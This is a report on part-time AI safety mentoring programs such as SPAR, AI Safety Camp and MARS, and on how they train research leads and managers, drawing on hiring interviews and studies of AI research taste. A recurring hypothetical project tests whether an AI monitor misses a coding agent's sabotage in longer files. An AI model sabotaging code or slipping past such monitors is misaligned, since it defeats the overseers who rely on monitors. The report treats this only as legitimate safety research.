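# Mentoring in Part-Time AI Safety Programs as Training for Research Leads

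## What research leads do and why AI safety is short of them

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several part-time programs bring newcomers into the field as mentees. A mentor proposes a small research project, chooses mentees to work on it, and supervises them for a few months. One such program is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a remote program of three-month projects run by the nonprofit Kairos. Many mentors are themselves PhD students or early-career researchers, and the programs present mentoring as a way for them to learn to manage research, which employers in the field say too few people can do.

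"Managing research" covers two jobs. A research lead chooses research questions, directs other people's work on them and is responsible for the result. A research manager supports researchers with planning, feedback and coordination, and usually does not choose the questions. A mentor does some of both jobs without holding either title.

In a hypothetical project, three mentees have twelve weeks to find out whether an AI monitor (a second model that reads a coding agent's work and flags sabotage) misses more sabotage when the files get longer. Before they start, the research lead has to decide whether the question is worth twelve weeks and whether one monitor and one set of coding tasks will be enough. In week five, the first results show that the monitor's accuracy has hardly changed. The lead then has to decide whether the team should try longer files, try subtler sabotage, or write up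 the result and stop. The lead is also responsible if it turns out later that the sabotage was so crude that any monitor would have caught it.

Meanwhile one mentee has exams coming up, and another has spent ten days struggling with the computing cluster without telling anyone. The draft has no deadline and no outside reader. A research manager notices and deals with these problems, and doesn't need an opinion on whether file length matters to do so. The mentees write the code and run the experiments, and if the project has no separate manager, the mentor does everything else.

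The lead's decisions draw on what researchers call research taste. MATS, a full-time AI safety research program that also studies the field's hiring needs, defines it as the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS considers it perhaps the most essential skill in technical safety research and the hardest to teach.

### The supervision bottleneck

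The same study gives the fullest account of why leads are scarce. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 people for MATS, including hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organizations based on its own knowledge of the field and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so it can't be used to count unfilled posts.

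The interviews offer an explanation for the shortage. Plenty of talented junior researchers want to enter the field, but few senior people can supervise them well. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organization with funds to hire more people can still overload its supervisors. It therefore stops hiring people who need supervision and looks for experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute almost immediately.

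A bad hire uses up supervision, the organization's scarcest resource, so employers rely on having worked with a candidate directly or on the word of a colleague whose judgment they trust. Interviewees found this more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications. Some added that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

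The shortage of supervisors perpetuates itself, because the juniors whom nobody has time to supervise might have become supervisors a few years later. MATS therefore wants the field to develop researchers who can "eventually mentor others". Internal rules on headcount also kept some larger organizations from hiring more people, even though they had the capacity to supervise them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of the published evidence, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. A contributor to an earlier MATS study estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more hires. At that ratio, employers would need 200 to 500 additional supervisors to hire all of one year's fellows. They won't hire them all, and the ratio is one person's estimate, but a few good appointments clearly wouldn't be enough to close the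 gap.

That earlier study dates from the winter and spring of 2024 and drew on 31 interviews. It began as a check on the common claim that AI safety lacks research leadership above all else, and the interviewers were only partly convinced. The claim held mainly for mid-sized organizations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even at those organizations people skills often mattered more than big ideas.

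MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors come up with new conceptual directions. Iterators run experiments quickly and well inside an existing agenda. Amplifiers know enough to contribute to the research but are most useful as managers and communicators. Most organizations wanted Iterators, and those with ten to thirty staff wanted Amplifiers even more. Few wanted another Connector, because most small organizations exist to pursue the ideas of the Connector who founded them. One reader objected that this was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The objection is fair, because existing employers are a poor guide to the value of people who might start something new.

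In late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators for current openings, but a majority of the technical organizations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS told a reader that nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. Its impression was that the three types still made sense, but that AI companies now wanted something like a Connector and an Iterator in one person, or at least an Iterator with extreme research taste. That is much closer to a research lead than what most employers wanted in 2024.

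### Two shortages

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a shorter account published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in January 2026, reports the views of Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. Kidd regards research management as a substantial bottleneck. The job requires some familiarity with safety research, interpersonal skill and management experience, and the people who care most about the field generally want to do research themselves. According to the piece, a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job very well.

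This shortage differs from the one in the MATS interviews, which is of senior researchers with enough judgment to direct others. In the invented project, a former executive coach could have found out in a day or two that a mentee was stuck on the cluster, but would have had little basis for deciding whether to try harder sabotage or give up when the results came in flat in week five.

MATS concluded in 2024 that many people outside AI safety have an Amplifier's skills, and that organizations often hire them successfully even when they have little background in the field. It thought hiring Connectors from outside was nearly impossible, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a long time doing it. If that's right, organizations can fill many management jobs by recruiting from outside, but the field has to train its own research leads, and it is already short of people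 to supervise them.

The two shortages affect each other. A manager who takes over planning and check-ins frees some of a lead's time to direct more people, but this only helps where there is already a lead. Employers also don't always want both abilities in one person. Several interviewees at growing organizations told MATS in 2024 that vision and taste seemed to come with less willingness to compromise, so they hired for people skills and left research direction to their existing leaders.

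Writers on the subject often blur the distinction between research leads and research managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the field as short of "more senior researchers who could mentor the juniors, e.g., as research managers", which treats the two jobs as one, but later repeats that a research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. The distinction matters for part-time mentors because regular meetings with mentees give them practice at the manager's job almost automatically, while practice at the lead's job depends on whether they really chose the question and have to decide what to drop.

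MATS, which reports the shortage, runs a training program and ends its 2025 study by asking for donations to future rounds. Kidd gave that study directional guidance and editorial support, supplied the views in the 80,000 Hours piece, and commented on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which itself relies on the MATS interviews. The three documents therefore provide much less evidence than three independent sources would. 80,000 Hours says Kidd's views match what it hears from other leaders in the field, but it doesn't name them. The interviewees' reports are also slanted, because how rare good candidates seem to a hiring manager depends partly on how high the bar is.

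The shortage could still be real. A lack of supervisors is an awkward finding for an organization that trains junior researchers, because every new graduate adds to the demand for supervision. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, also called managers the most important role it was hiring for and expected management capacity to limit its growth. That supports the claim that managers are scarce, but the case for a shortage of people who set research direction depends much more on the MATS interviews.

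### How AI automation changes the demand

The people MATS interviewed expect AI to make the shortage worse. Some teams at the leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" within three years, and they are moving toward agents that build whole features unaided. Senior engineers get far more out of these tools than juniors because they notice badly designed code and send it back, while juniors often accept it and accumulate code that someone later has to rewrite. The interviewees expect that within two to five years, demand will fall for juniors who carry out technical work and rise for people with research taste and strategic judgment who can direct AI systems.

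That forecast assumes AI will remain worse at taste than at execution. Several groups tested this in 2026, and their results varied with the part of taste they measured.

The test closest to the lead's job in AI safety measures how well AI models judge research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write 135 proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, argued over their disagreements in pairs and then scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a rater had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and asked AI models which of the two the rater had preferred. Other researchers' scores matched the rater's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and no other model did measurably better than chance.

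The models failed partly because they gave each proposal too much credit for answering its motivating question well, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had the same question. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored within the range of chance, even though it came out after Fable 5.

The human scores are also relevant to mentoring, because the raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, roughly the same as a junior mentor. Before any discussion, raters agreed with each other 53% of the time on which of two proposals for the same question was better. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when only strongly confident preferences were counted, and the 77% comes from only the clearest cases. The raters had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. A reader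 of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The low agreement may therefore reflect haste more than a lack of taste. Either way, a mentor can't settle whether a project idea is good by asking one colleague for a quick opinion.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and 24 human experts design experiments on eight machine-learning problems, with at least two experts on each problem. Everyone worked through the same AI coder, which ran the experiments they proposed, so programming skill made no difference. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has been doubling every three months since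 December 2025. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance, so the study did not test a research lead's first decision, which is what to work on. They also chose problems with quick, easily checked results.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions.

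*IdeaTaste* (2026), a large comparison, seems to point the other way. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, drawn from research literature up to the end of 2025, with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers on problems and motivations far more often than on concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked them down most on their chances of success. The results conflict with *TasteVal* partly because models in *TasteVal* could run an experiment, look at the result and try again, while those in *IdeaTaste* had to commit to a written plan. Identifying a problem that a whole community is about to work on is also less impressive than choosing a better one. Reviewers gave the lowest ratings to the *IdeaTaste* proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models' most independent choices were their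 weakest.

The MATS forecast therefore holds up for the part of the lead's job that involves choosing questions, but looks doubtful for designing experiments. In the invented project, once someone had decided to study file length, a current model might well plan the runs better than the mentor could. Models still do badly at judgments such as whether file length was worth twelve weeks of three people's time.

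Supervision will also remain necessary. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone still has to read the models' output and decide whether to believe it, and that person may soon have more AI agents than mentees on their team.

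## How a SPAR round works for the mentor

SPAR began in spring 2023 as a project of the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students. It brought together 38 participants and 12 researchers from organizations including Redwood Research and Anthropic. The group borrowed the name and much of the design from a program at Stanford.

Student groups had run research programs before, but they struggled to find supervisors for the projects. In a report on the first round, SPAR (2023) suggested recruiting mentors who were earlier in their careers. MATS had a very high bar for mentors and relied mostly on established researchers. The Berkeley organizers thought that graduate students and some MATS participants could also mentor, as long as they had exciting project ideas and were willing to guide a team of undergraduates. The organizers wanted to make more projects happen and did not discuss what the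 mentors might learn.

The Berkeley organizers reported spending little time on the projects once work had started, which made it harder to notice which ones were going off track. Organizers of a similar program in Oxford took a more active role and assigned project tasks themselves. The Berkeley group didn't plan to go that far, but wanted to stay better informed in future rounds and help projects correct course.

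Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford then ran the program together, according to SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*. Sett, in *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, counted 18 projects in the first wave of fall 2023. Kairos took over with the spring 2025 round, which offered 46 projects. By fall 2025 it had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries, and SPAR advertised more than 130 projects for spring 2026. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the fall 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees (Kairos, 2026).

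The Spring 2026 round had about three mentees for every mentor. At that ratio, 500 mentees need more than 160 mentors, so SPAR would find it hard to run a round that size without junior mentors.

### Eligibility and the proposal

SPAR used to accept almost any mentor. In 2024, mentors did not have to apply, according to SPAR's *Information on being a mentor*. The organizers expected to host every proposal and wrote privately to mentors whose projects didn't fit the guidelines. Mentors had to give only one hour a week and could let the students manage the project among themselves.

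SPAR's requirements for mentors are now higher. According to its *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* (March 2026), mentors typically need at least the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and professionals at AI labs can propose any project in SPAR's focus areas, which range from technical safety and policy to biosecurity. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars must propose projects close to their existing research. Anyone else needs clear credentials for their project, and SPAR accepts undergraduates only in exceptional circumstances. Mentors don't need to have mentored before, and SPAR (2025) said in its call for Fall 2025 mentors that new mentors would receive guidance.

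The rule for junior mentors protects mentees from depending on someone who is learning a new topic and learning to supervise at the same time. But it also limits the mentor's practice in choosing research questions. A second-year PhD student whose own supervisor chose the research area will be picking from a fairly small set.

The mentor applies with a proposal for a project that mentees can finish in three months at 5 to 20 hours a week each, with a team the mentor can realistically supervise. The proposal also needs a theory of change, an explanation of how the work could help prevent a catastrophe. For the invented project on AI monitors, the theory might be that companies rely on monitors to catch sabotage by coding agents, and should split up long files or add other checks if monitors miss more sabotage in them. If accuracy doesn't drop in long files, companies can put that effort elsewhere.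 If the mentor can't say what anyone would do differently after seeing the results, the project probably has the wrong question.

Writing the proposal is the round's best practice in research taste, because the mentor has to decide what is worth three months of other people's time. Some projects give less of this practice than others. An older SPAR mentor page lists replications of published work among its examples, and a mentor who proposes one still has to scope it but takes the question from the original work.

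SPAR decides whether to accept the proposal and, if it does, advertises it to applicants. Acceptance is only weak evidence that the question was good, because the raters in *TASTE* often disagreed.

### Choosing mentees

The mentor sets the requirements, writes the application questions, reads the answers, interviews promising applicants and makes the final choice. This is practice in hiring, and a mentor who chooses badly has to supervise that mentee for three months. The mentor can reject every applicant and cancel the project, but only until they accept someone.

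SPAR handles much of the administration. It gives mentors a table of their applicants early in the application period, so they can start interviewing before the deadline, and it will send acceptances and rejections if they ask. The older page also offered help with screening applicants. By March 2026 SPAR was offering administrative help and guidance on managing the process.

The number of applications a mentor has to read varies widely. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in fall 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. Well-known mentors and organizations usually attract the most applicants. A little-known PhD student will therefore tend to have less to read, but also fewer good candidates to choose from, and may end up with mentees who need more supervision. Kairos found that many of the additional applications in fall 2026 were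 weaker, although the number of strong ones also rose.

### From the first meeting to Demo Day

SPAR expects mentors to meet the whole team every week and each mentee individually every week or two, keep in touch through a chat platform, and set up a system for tracking tasks. This guidance comes from the older mentor page, and SPAR leaves the format to the mentor.

Most of this is the research manager's job. In an individual meeting, the mentor should find out about the mentee stuck on the computing cluster, provided the mentor asks to see what ran that week and doesn't settle for "it's going fine". The schedule doesn't set a time for the lead's decisions. After the flat results in week five, the team can carry on as planned, and nothing in the program forces the mentor to make a decision.

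SPAR required a midterm and a final report from every project in Spring 2025, according to its *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* (2025). It has since described the requirement as regular written reports, which it uses to make sure mentees keep making progress. For the mentor, a report is a chance to practice giving feedback on an argument and to ask whether the original plan still makes sense.

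Reports also give the organizers some of the information they lacked in 2023, but they are limited as a warning system. A midterm report arrives about halfway through, which is late for a mentee who lost ten days in week two. Mentees also write the reports, and they can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. A report on the monitor project could look excellent even if the sabotage was far too crude, so someone, usually the mentor, has to check the files.

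SPAR ends the round with Demo Day, a virtual conference where teams present posters and short talks to visitors from other AI safety organizations. SPAR counted more than 90 projects at the Fall 2025 event. According to its *Research program for AI risks*, the previous year's prizes came to $7,000 in total. The fixed date makes the team stop running experiments and decide what its results support. The mentor learns something about finishing a project and about how much a mentee's first draft can overclaim.

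Continuing after the three-month round is optional. SPAR reports that many mentors and mentees keep working together, and that some mentors hire their mentees. The mentor has to judge whether the question deserves more time and whether each mentee does good work with less supervision. The mentor can judge a mentee's independence better from a continued project than from three months of work.

A mentor who would rather try again with a new question may have to wait. SPAR runs twice a year, and in January 2026 it told applicants that the next round would probably not come until fall.

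### What the hours allow

SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week, though the upper figure has varied. SPAR expected most mentors to give 2 to 12 hours in Spring 2025, and in its Fall 2025 call it gave the range as 2 to 15.

Suppose three mentees each work 10 hours a week for 13 weeks, and their mentor works 5 hours a week. The mentees put in 390 hours and the mentor 65, or six hours of mentee work for each hour of the mentor's. This is why mentoring appeals to people who have more ideas than time to pursue them.

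A one-hour team meeting and three half-hour individual meetings take 2.5 hours a week, or 32.5 hours over the round, which is half of the mentor's time. The mentor has the other 32.5 hours to read the code, check the results, comment on drafts and answer messages. The same meetings take 58.5 of the mentees' combined hours, which leaves them 331.5 hours for research. Outside meetings, the mentor therefore has just under six minutes for every hour of work the mentees do.

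The picture changes a lot across the range that SPAR allows:

| Mentor's hours per week | Total over 13 weeks | Meetings | Left for code, drafts and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 32.5 | None (6.5 hours short) |
| 5 | 65 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 130 | 32.5 | 97.5 |

The minimum of two hours a week is workable with one mentee, but with three it doesn't cover the meetings. Holding individual meetings every other week would cut meeting time to 1.75 hours a week, leaving only 15 minutes for everything else. The mentor would hear about the project in meetings and hardly ever look at the work, so a problem like the crude sabotage would be easy to miss.

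Screening applicants takes additional time before the round begins. If each application takes five minutes to read and each interview takes half an hour, a mentor with five applications can interview everyone and finish in about three hours. The most popular project's 249 applications would take almost 21 hours to read, and nine interviews would bring the total to just over 25. That is nearly as long as a 5-hour mentor later spends checking mentees' work. Stricter requirements or a short test task would reduce the reading, and working out which requirements predict good work is part of learning to hire.

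### Grants and pay

Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing time and access to AI models. The mentor has to estimate what the experiments will cost and decide which ones are worth paying for, as a research lead would with a larger budget.

The grants don't pay for the mentor's time. The older mentor page states that SPAR pays neither mentors nor mentees. This had apparently not changed by summer 2026, when Kairos' *Head of SPAR* listed stipends for either group among ideas under consideration. A few months later, Kairos announced $50 million in funding over two years. It planned to hire more staff for SPAR and economize less on expenses such as computing, but it did not announce stipends.

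In the example, the mentor works between 68 and 90 unpaid hours, depending on the number of applications. In return, they get research help, whatever they learn about leading a project, and possibly a paper and a future collaborator.

### How SPAR presents the role

SPAR has described that last benefit differently in different places. On its home page for the Spring 2025 round, it told mentors they would learn to mentor others, which it called "an extremely important and neglected skill" in AI safety. It said junior mentors could also "try their fit for leading research". That offer is modest but sensible, because a person can find out in three months that they dislike supervising or are better at it than they expected.

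SPAR's later announcements promise something slightly different. When it announced the Fall 2025 projects (SPAR, 2025) and when it called for Spring 2026 mentors, SPAR said that mentors would develop research management skills. By the time the Spring 2026 projects opened to mentees, the wording had become research management experience. The change may be accidental, but experience is the safer promise, because anyone who completes a round has it, whether or not they got better at managing research.

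By contrast, the mentor page from March 2026 gives four reasons to apply: help with research, funding, long-term collaborators and the chance to train the next generation of researchers. It doesn't mention that the mentor might learn anything. This probably reflects the intended reader, since an established researcher at an AI company is more likely to want capable assistants than practice at running meetings, though a PhD student may want both. The page was in use within months of the announcements, so it isn't good evidence that SPAR had given up on developing mentors.

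### Training, assessment and research managers

SPAR selects its mentors, and on an older page for mentees it promised to vet both mentors and projects. These checks assess whether a mentor is ready to start. SPAR doesn't describe a course for mentors, a standard they have to meet by the end, or an assessment of how well they led the project. The 2024 schedule did include feedback reports at the midpoint and the end, which could have helped organizers notice and deal with a mentor who was doing badly. But feedback for that purpose is different from an evaluation that a mentor could learn from or show to an employer.

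SPAR describes fairly light support for mentors. New mentors get guidance, and all mentors get help with the application process and some resources for working with their team. In late 2025, Kairos advertised for a contractor to run workshops and write practical guides and templates, all for mentees.

Kairos now plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support newer or less experienced mentors. According to Kairos' *SPAR Research Manager*, a draft job description from June 2026, they would check in regularly with mentors, answer their questions, help them scope projects and step in when there is trouble with a mentee. They would also have short individual conversations with mentees, follow up when midterm feedback points to a problem, and organize monthly workshops or talks for mentors and mentees.

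This would address the weakness the Berkeley organizers found in 2023. Someone other than the mentor would talk to the mentees during the project, and a mentee who didn't want to tell the mentor they were stuck might tell the research manager. A new mentor could also ask the research manager whether a silent mentee needs a reminder, an easier task or a frank conversation.

It would help less with the lead's side of the job. Kairos wants people who are organized, good in one-to-one conversations and familiar enough with AI safety to talk with mentors about their research, but it doesn't ask for a record of leading research.

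How much attention each mentor gets will depend on how many research managers Kairos hires. Kairos expects the head of SPAR to be managing at least two people within a year. If two research managers divided the Spring 2026 round between them, each would have about 65 mentors and 200 mentees. Talking to every mentor for half an hour once a fortnight would take each manager about 16 hours a week, not counting any time with mentees. Concentrating on first-time mentors, who probably have the most to gain, would make the job much more manageable.

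## Other part-time ways to practise leading research

AI Safety Camp is an online program that runs from January to April. Its project leads, called research leads before the 2026 edition, propose a project, choose a team and guide it for about three months, as SPAR mentors do. The program requires them to commit at least ten hours a week and expects them to take an active part in the work, while a SPAR mentor can run a project on two hours a week.

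### AI Safety Camp

Someone can qualify to lead a research project at AI Safety Camp with a year of a PhD, a completed research program such as MATS or an earlier camp, or a research internship at an AI safety organization. SPAR has a higher bar and keeps junior mentors to projects close to their existing research. AI Safety Camp mainly wants leads to understand their idea and why it matters, so a second-year student could propose the monitor project without having studied monitors.

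Applicants can base a proposal on someone else's idea if they cite it, so someone with the title of research lead may not have practiced finding a question. The 2026 edition also welcomed projects to stop harmful AI development, for example by organizing tech workers to bargain collectively. Leading one of those projects could teach someone a lot about running a team but much less about research.

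AI Safety Camp's organizers give leads most of their help before the project starts. For the 2025 edition, applicants had four weeks after the first deadline to improve their proposals. The organizer whose interests were closest to the project commented on the draft, and former leads and a few other trusted people could also comment. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call. The organizers then judged the revised proposals.

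They asked how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could finish it in three months, and whether the lead had the skills and time to complete it. They also asked about possible harms, and rejected projects they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

For the monitor project, a former lead might ask in October how hard the sabotage will be to spot. If nobody asks, the team might not find out until April that any monitor would have caught the sabotage. Answering such questions and rewriting the plan is good practice in scoping, and an applicant gets some of it even if the organizers reject the project.

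In a fundraiser for its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp said it intended to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously during applications, partly so that participants develop "stronger research intuitions". This comes close to promising to train research taste, though it is still only a plan.

Once the organizers accept a proposal, the lead reviews applications and picks the team. *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, an organizer's account of the format, explains that handing this job to leads saved the organizers a lot of time and let the program grow. The organizer regrets that participants no longer all help come up with project ideas, but thinks the change was worth it. The account also mentions that the lead is not always the most senior person on the team. A PhD student may therefore have to direct someone who knows more than they do. This is a common problem for research leads,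 though SPAR's higher bar for mentors makes it less likely.

The 2025 research period lasted fifteen working weeks, so a lead who gave the minimum spent 150 hours on the project. With three team members and the meeting schedule from the SPAR example, the lead would have 7.5 hours a week left after meetings, three times as much as a SPAR mentor who works 5 hours a week. That is enough time to read the code properly, but a lead could also spend it on their own experiments and neglect everyone else's.

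A lead can hand over some of the management. In its 2024 edition, AI Safety Camp let projects appoint a team coordinator, a team member who made sure meetings were scheduled and checked on people's progress. This suits a lead who has good ideas but is disorganised, though that lead then gets less practice at organising, which is where they are weakest.

Pay has been low and unreliable. Leads could apply for $1,500 for the 2025 program, which works out to $10 an hour for someone working the minimum hours. When the organizers invited proposals for 2026, they had no money for stipends and expected that any late grant would cover only participants in low-income countries. The fundraiser budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, far less than a SPAR project can apply for, so a camp lead makes fewer decisions about expensive experiments.

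AI Safety Camp mainly offers leads a team and help with their plan. SPAR has promised mentors that they would develop research management skills, but the camp did not promise leads this in its 2025 invitation. Leading a camp team would still teach much the same things, and leads would spend more hours on it, but nobody at the camp commits to assessing how well they ran the team.

### MARS and the mentor's research manager

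MARS is a part-time program run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in England. It begins with a week in person and continues remotely for two to three months. According to the Hub's *MARS 2.0*, teams in the early 2025 round met weekly with their mentors and research managers. The organizers expected mentors to spend about ten hours on the project in the first week and then check in every week or two.

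In MARS, the mentor chooses the project. For the summer 2025 round, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Mentor Application* asked for "moderate to advanced experience" in AI safety research or policy and for ideas that would fit into three months. The organizers screen applicants for the team first, sometimes with a coding test or written assignment. Mentors can then set their own questions, interviews or take-home tasks. The *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*, for the round that began in December 2025, said that applying to a single mentor could take up to two hours. Mentors therefore still practice choosing people, but they don't have to assess most of the weak applications.

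MARS also paid its mentors $30 an hour in summer 2025, covered accommodation for the first week and reimbursed up to about $400 in travel costs. A mentor who worked ten hours in that week and two hours in each of the ten remote weeks would have earned $900.

Other fellowships describe in more detail how a mentor and a research manager can share the work. At ERA, a Cambridge fellowship on existential risks, mentors in 2023 adjusted the scope of projects, discussed the research with fellows and commented on their work. Research managers hired the fellows, helped them find mentors, tracked their progress and helped them deal with obstacles. They also stepped in when a mentor and a fellow weren't communicating well. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes a similar division. The manager makes sure that fellows set goals and timelines, and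 supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the work.

If MARS teams divide the work in the same way, the mentor practises the lead's job, but someone else does much of the manager's job, such as noticing that a mentee is stuck on the computing cluster.

This is probably better for the mentees. ERA warned that new managers often try to fit managing in between their other commitments, and almost every part-time mentor has some. But a SPAR mentor who forgets to check on people eventually has to deal with the consequences and may learn from them, whereas a MARS mentor with a good research manager may never notice that they forgot. The arrangement teaches management only if the mentor pays attention to what the manager does, for example by asking how the manager found out about the cluster.

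ERA's experience also shows that the division between the mentor's and manager's roles varies. In its survey, most fellows found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their research with their mentor than with their manager. For some, though, the manager's knowledge of the subject "profoundly shaped" the project. Some complained that the managers were too junior. A junior manager with the right expertise can evidently influence the research, but isn't guaranteed much say in it.

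### Three months as a research manager

Several fellowships hire research managers on short or part-time contracts, so someone who wants the manager's side of this arrangement can apply for it directly. Pivotal Research, which runs a research fellowship in London, sought managers for early 2025 who would help select fellows, review and refine their proposals, and match them with mentors. During the fellowship, the managers would hold weekly check-ins, organize workshops and talks, and advise fellows on their careers.

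ERA's managers spent an hour a week meeting each fellow and half an hour preparing. Comments on drafts, conversations about ideas and informal chats could take up to three more hours. At the minimum of an hour and a half per fellow, GovAI's load of 10 to 15 fellows would take a manager 15 to 22.5 hours a week, not counting time spent reading drafts.

Such a contract makes the most sense for a technical researcher who has finished some projects but hasn't yet found a full-time job. The usual next step is another three-month fellowship as a mentee. A researcher who instead manages five groups, each with one mentor and three or four mentees, sees five projects in three months, while joining them one after another would take fifteen. The manager also sees how different mentors run their teams and which early signs of trouble turn out to matter. Little of this is written down, so it is hard to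 learn without being around many projects.

The manager also practises setting priorities, dividing up work, keeping a discouraged team going and getting a paper submitted, all of which they will need if they later run their own group. Having managed five teams looks good in an application for a team-lead job or for a grant to start a group, especially if some of the teams published. Someone without a first-author paper may still gain more from writing one, but someone who already has several would probably gain more from the management experience.

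Another advantage is that the manager meets more people, working with five mentors, often from different organizations, and with 15 to 20 mentees, some of whom will get jobs in the field. The five mentors are valuable as potential references because employers rely so heavily on personal recommendations. However, a mentor who has seen someone rescue a failing schedule can't say much about whether that person picks good research questions. A mentee works more closely with just one mentor, but that mentor sees their research and may hire them.

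The field may also benefit, because research managers are scarce. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reports that participants there estimate they get 18% more done because of research management. With about six participants per manager, that adds up to roughly the output of one extra participant. Filan considers the figures plausible but not obviously right, and people are not very good at estimating how productive they would have been without help. The benefit also depends on whether the program could have hired someone just as good.

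The contract has considerable drawbacks. The researcher's own agenda stops for three months, existing projects may lose momentum, and looking after other people can be emotionally draining. Comparing the contract with another spell as a mentee also makes it look better than it is, because a researcher with enough experience to manage five groups could often lead a project at AI Safety Camp or SPAR instead. They would then make the decisions that a research manager mostly watches other people make.

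In *Research Manager, AI Safety*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative tells applicants that its research managers won't set research directions or objectives, because those belong to mentors and fellows. Some jobs come closer to leading research. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a spring 2026 listing for a part-time, fixed-term post, included giving feedback on methods and project direction. Even in that role, giving advice is easier than choosing. For example, in week five of the monitor project, a manager can recommend subtler sabotage, see the mentor choose longer files, and never find out which would have worked.

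For someone without a job, pay may decide which option to take. Principles of Intelligence's *Research Manager* offered $6,000 to $9,000 a month, plus accommodation, for the equivalent of 4.5 to 5 months of full-time work on its winter 2026–27 fellowship in Cape Town. That comes to between $27,000 and $45,000. The contract is also a trial for a permanent job, but it takes up most of the winter. *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, another spring 2026 listing, described a lighter role overseeing five to eight projects for about 5 to 20 hours a week, at £62,000 to £75,000 a year pro rata.

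Not everyone who would learn from these contracts is eligible for them. Principles of Intelligence required applicants to have supported researchers day to day, though not necessarily in a formal role. Mentoring a SPAR project is one way to get that experience, so it may make sense for many junior researchers to run one project before managing several.

### The routes compared

All of these routes are short, so they can cover only part of a research lead's job. A research lead has to choose the next question based on the last result, and a single round usually ends before that. A mentor who continues a project or returns with a related one gets some of this practice. The last row of the table lists the other parts of the job that each route tends to leave out.

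| | SPAR mentor | AI Safety Camp lead | MARS mentor | Contract research manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Mentor, within limits if junior | Lead, who may adopt another person's idea | Mentor | Usually mentors and fellows |
| Who chooses the team | Mentor | Lead | Mentor, after the organizers' screening | Program staff or mentors, sometimes with the manager's help |
| Projects seen closely | Their own | Their own | Their own | Often five or more |
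| Support and feedback | Guidance for new mentors; help with administration | Comments and a call on the proposal; sometimes a team coordinator | A research manager alongside the team | Depends on the employer |
| Pay | None | Up to $1,500 in 2025; no stipend funds when 2026 applications opened | $30 an hour in summer 2025 | A salary or contractor's fee |
| Left unpractised | For junior mentors, choosing questions outside their own area; at two hours a week, checking the work | Finding a question, if the idea is borrowed; running the team, if a coordinator does it; managing a large research budget | Much of the planning and day-to-day problem-solving | Choosing the question, deciding what to drop and answering for the result |

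## What mentors learn and how good the evidence is

Few people have written publicly about what they learned as mentors in SPAR or a similar program. The most detailed account is *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI*, by an early-career researcher who ran two SPAR projects. It gives only the mentor's view, but the researcher is frank about what went wrong.

### Two rounds as a SPAR mentor

The mentor had worked for a year on a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and then spent about three months failing to decide what to do next. The mentor developed the idea for the first SPAR project during ARENA, a machine-learning engineering course in London. A researcher from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, helped build a rough version of the experiment in a weekend. The mentor therefore started the round with a question of their own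 and some evidence that the experiment could work.

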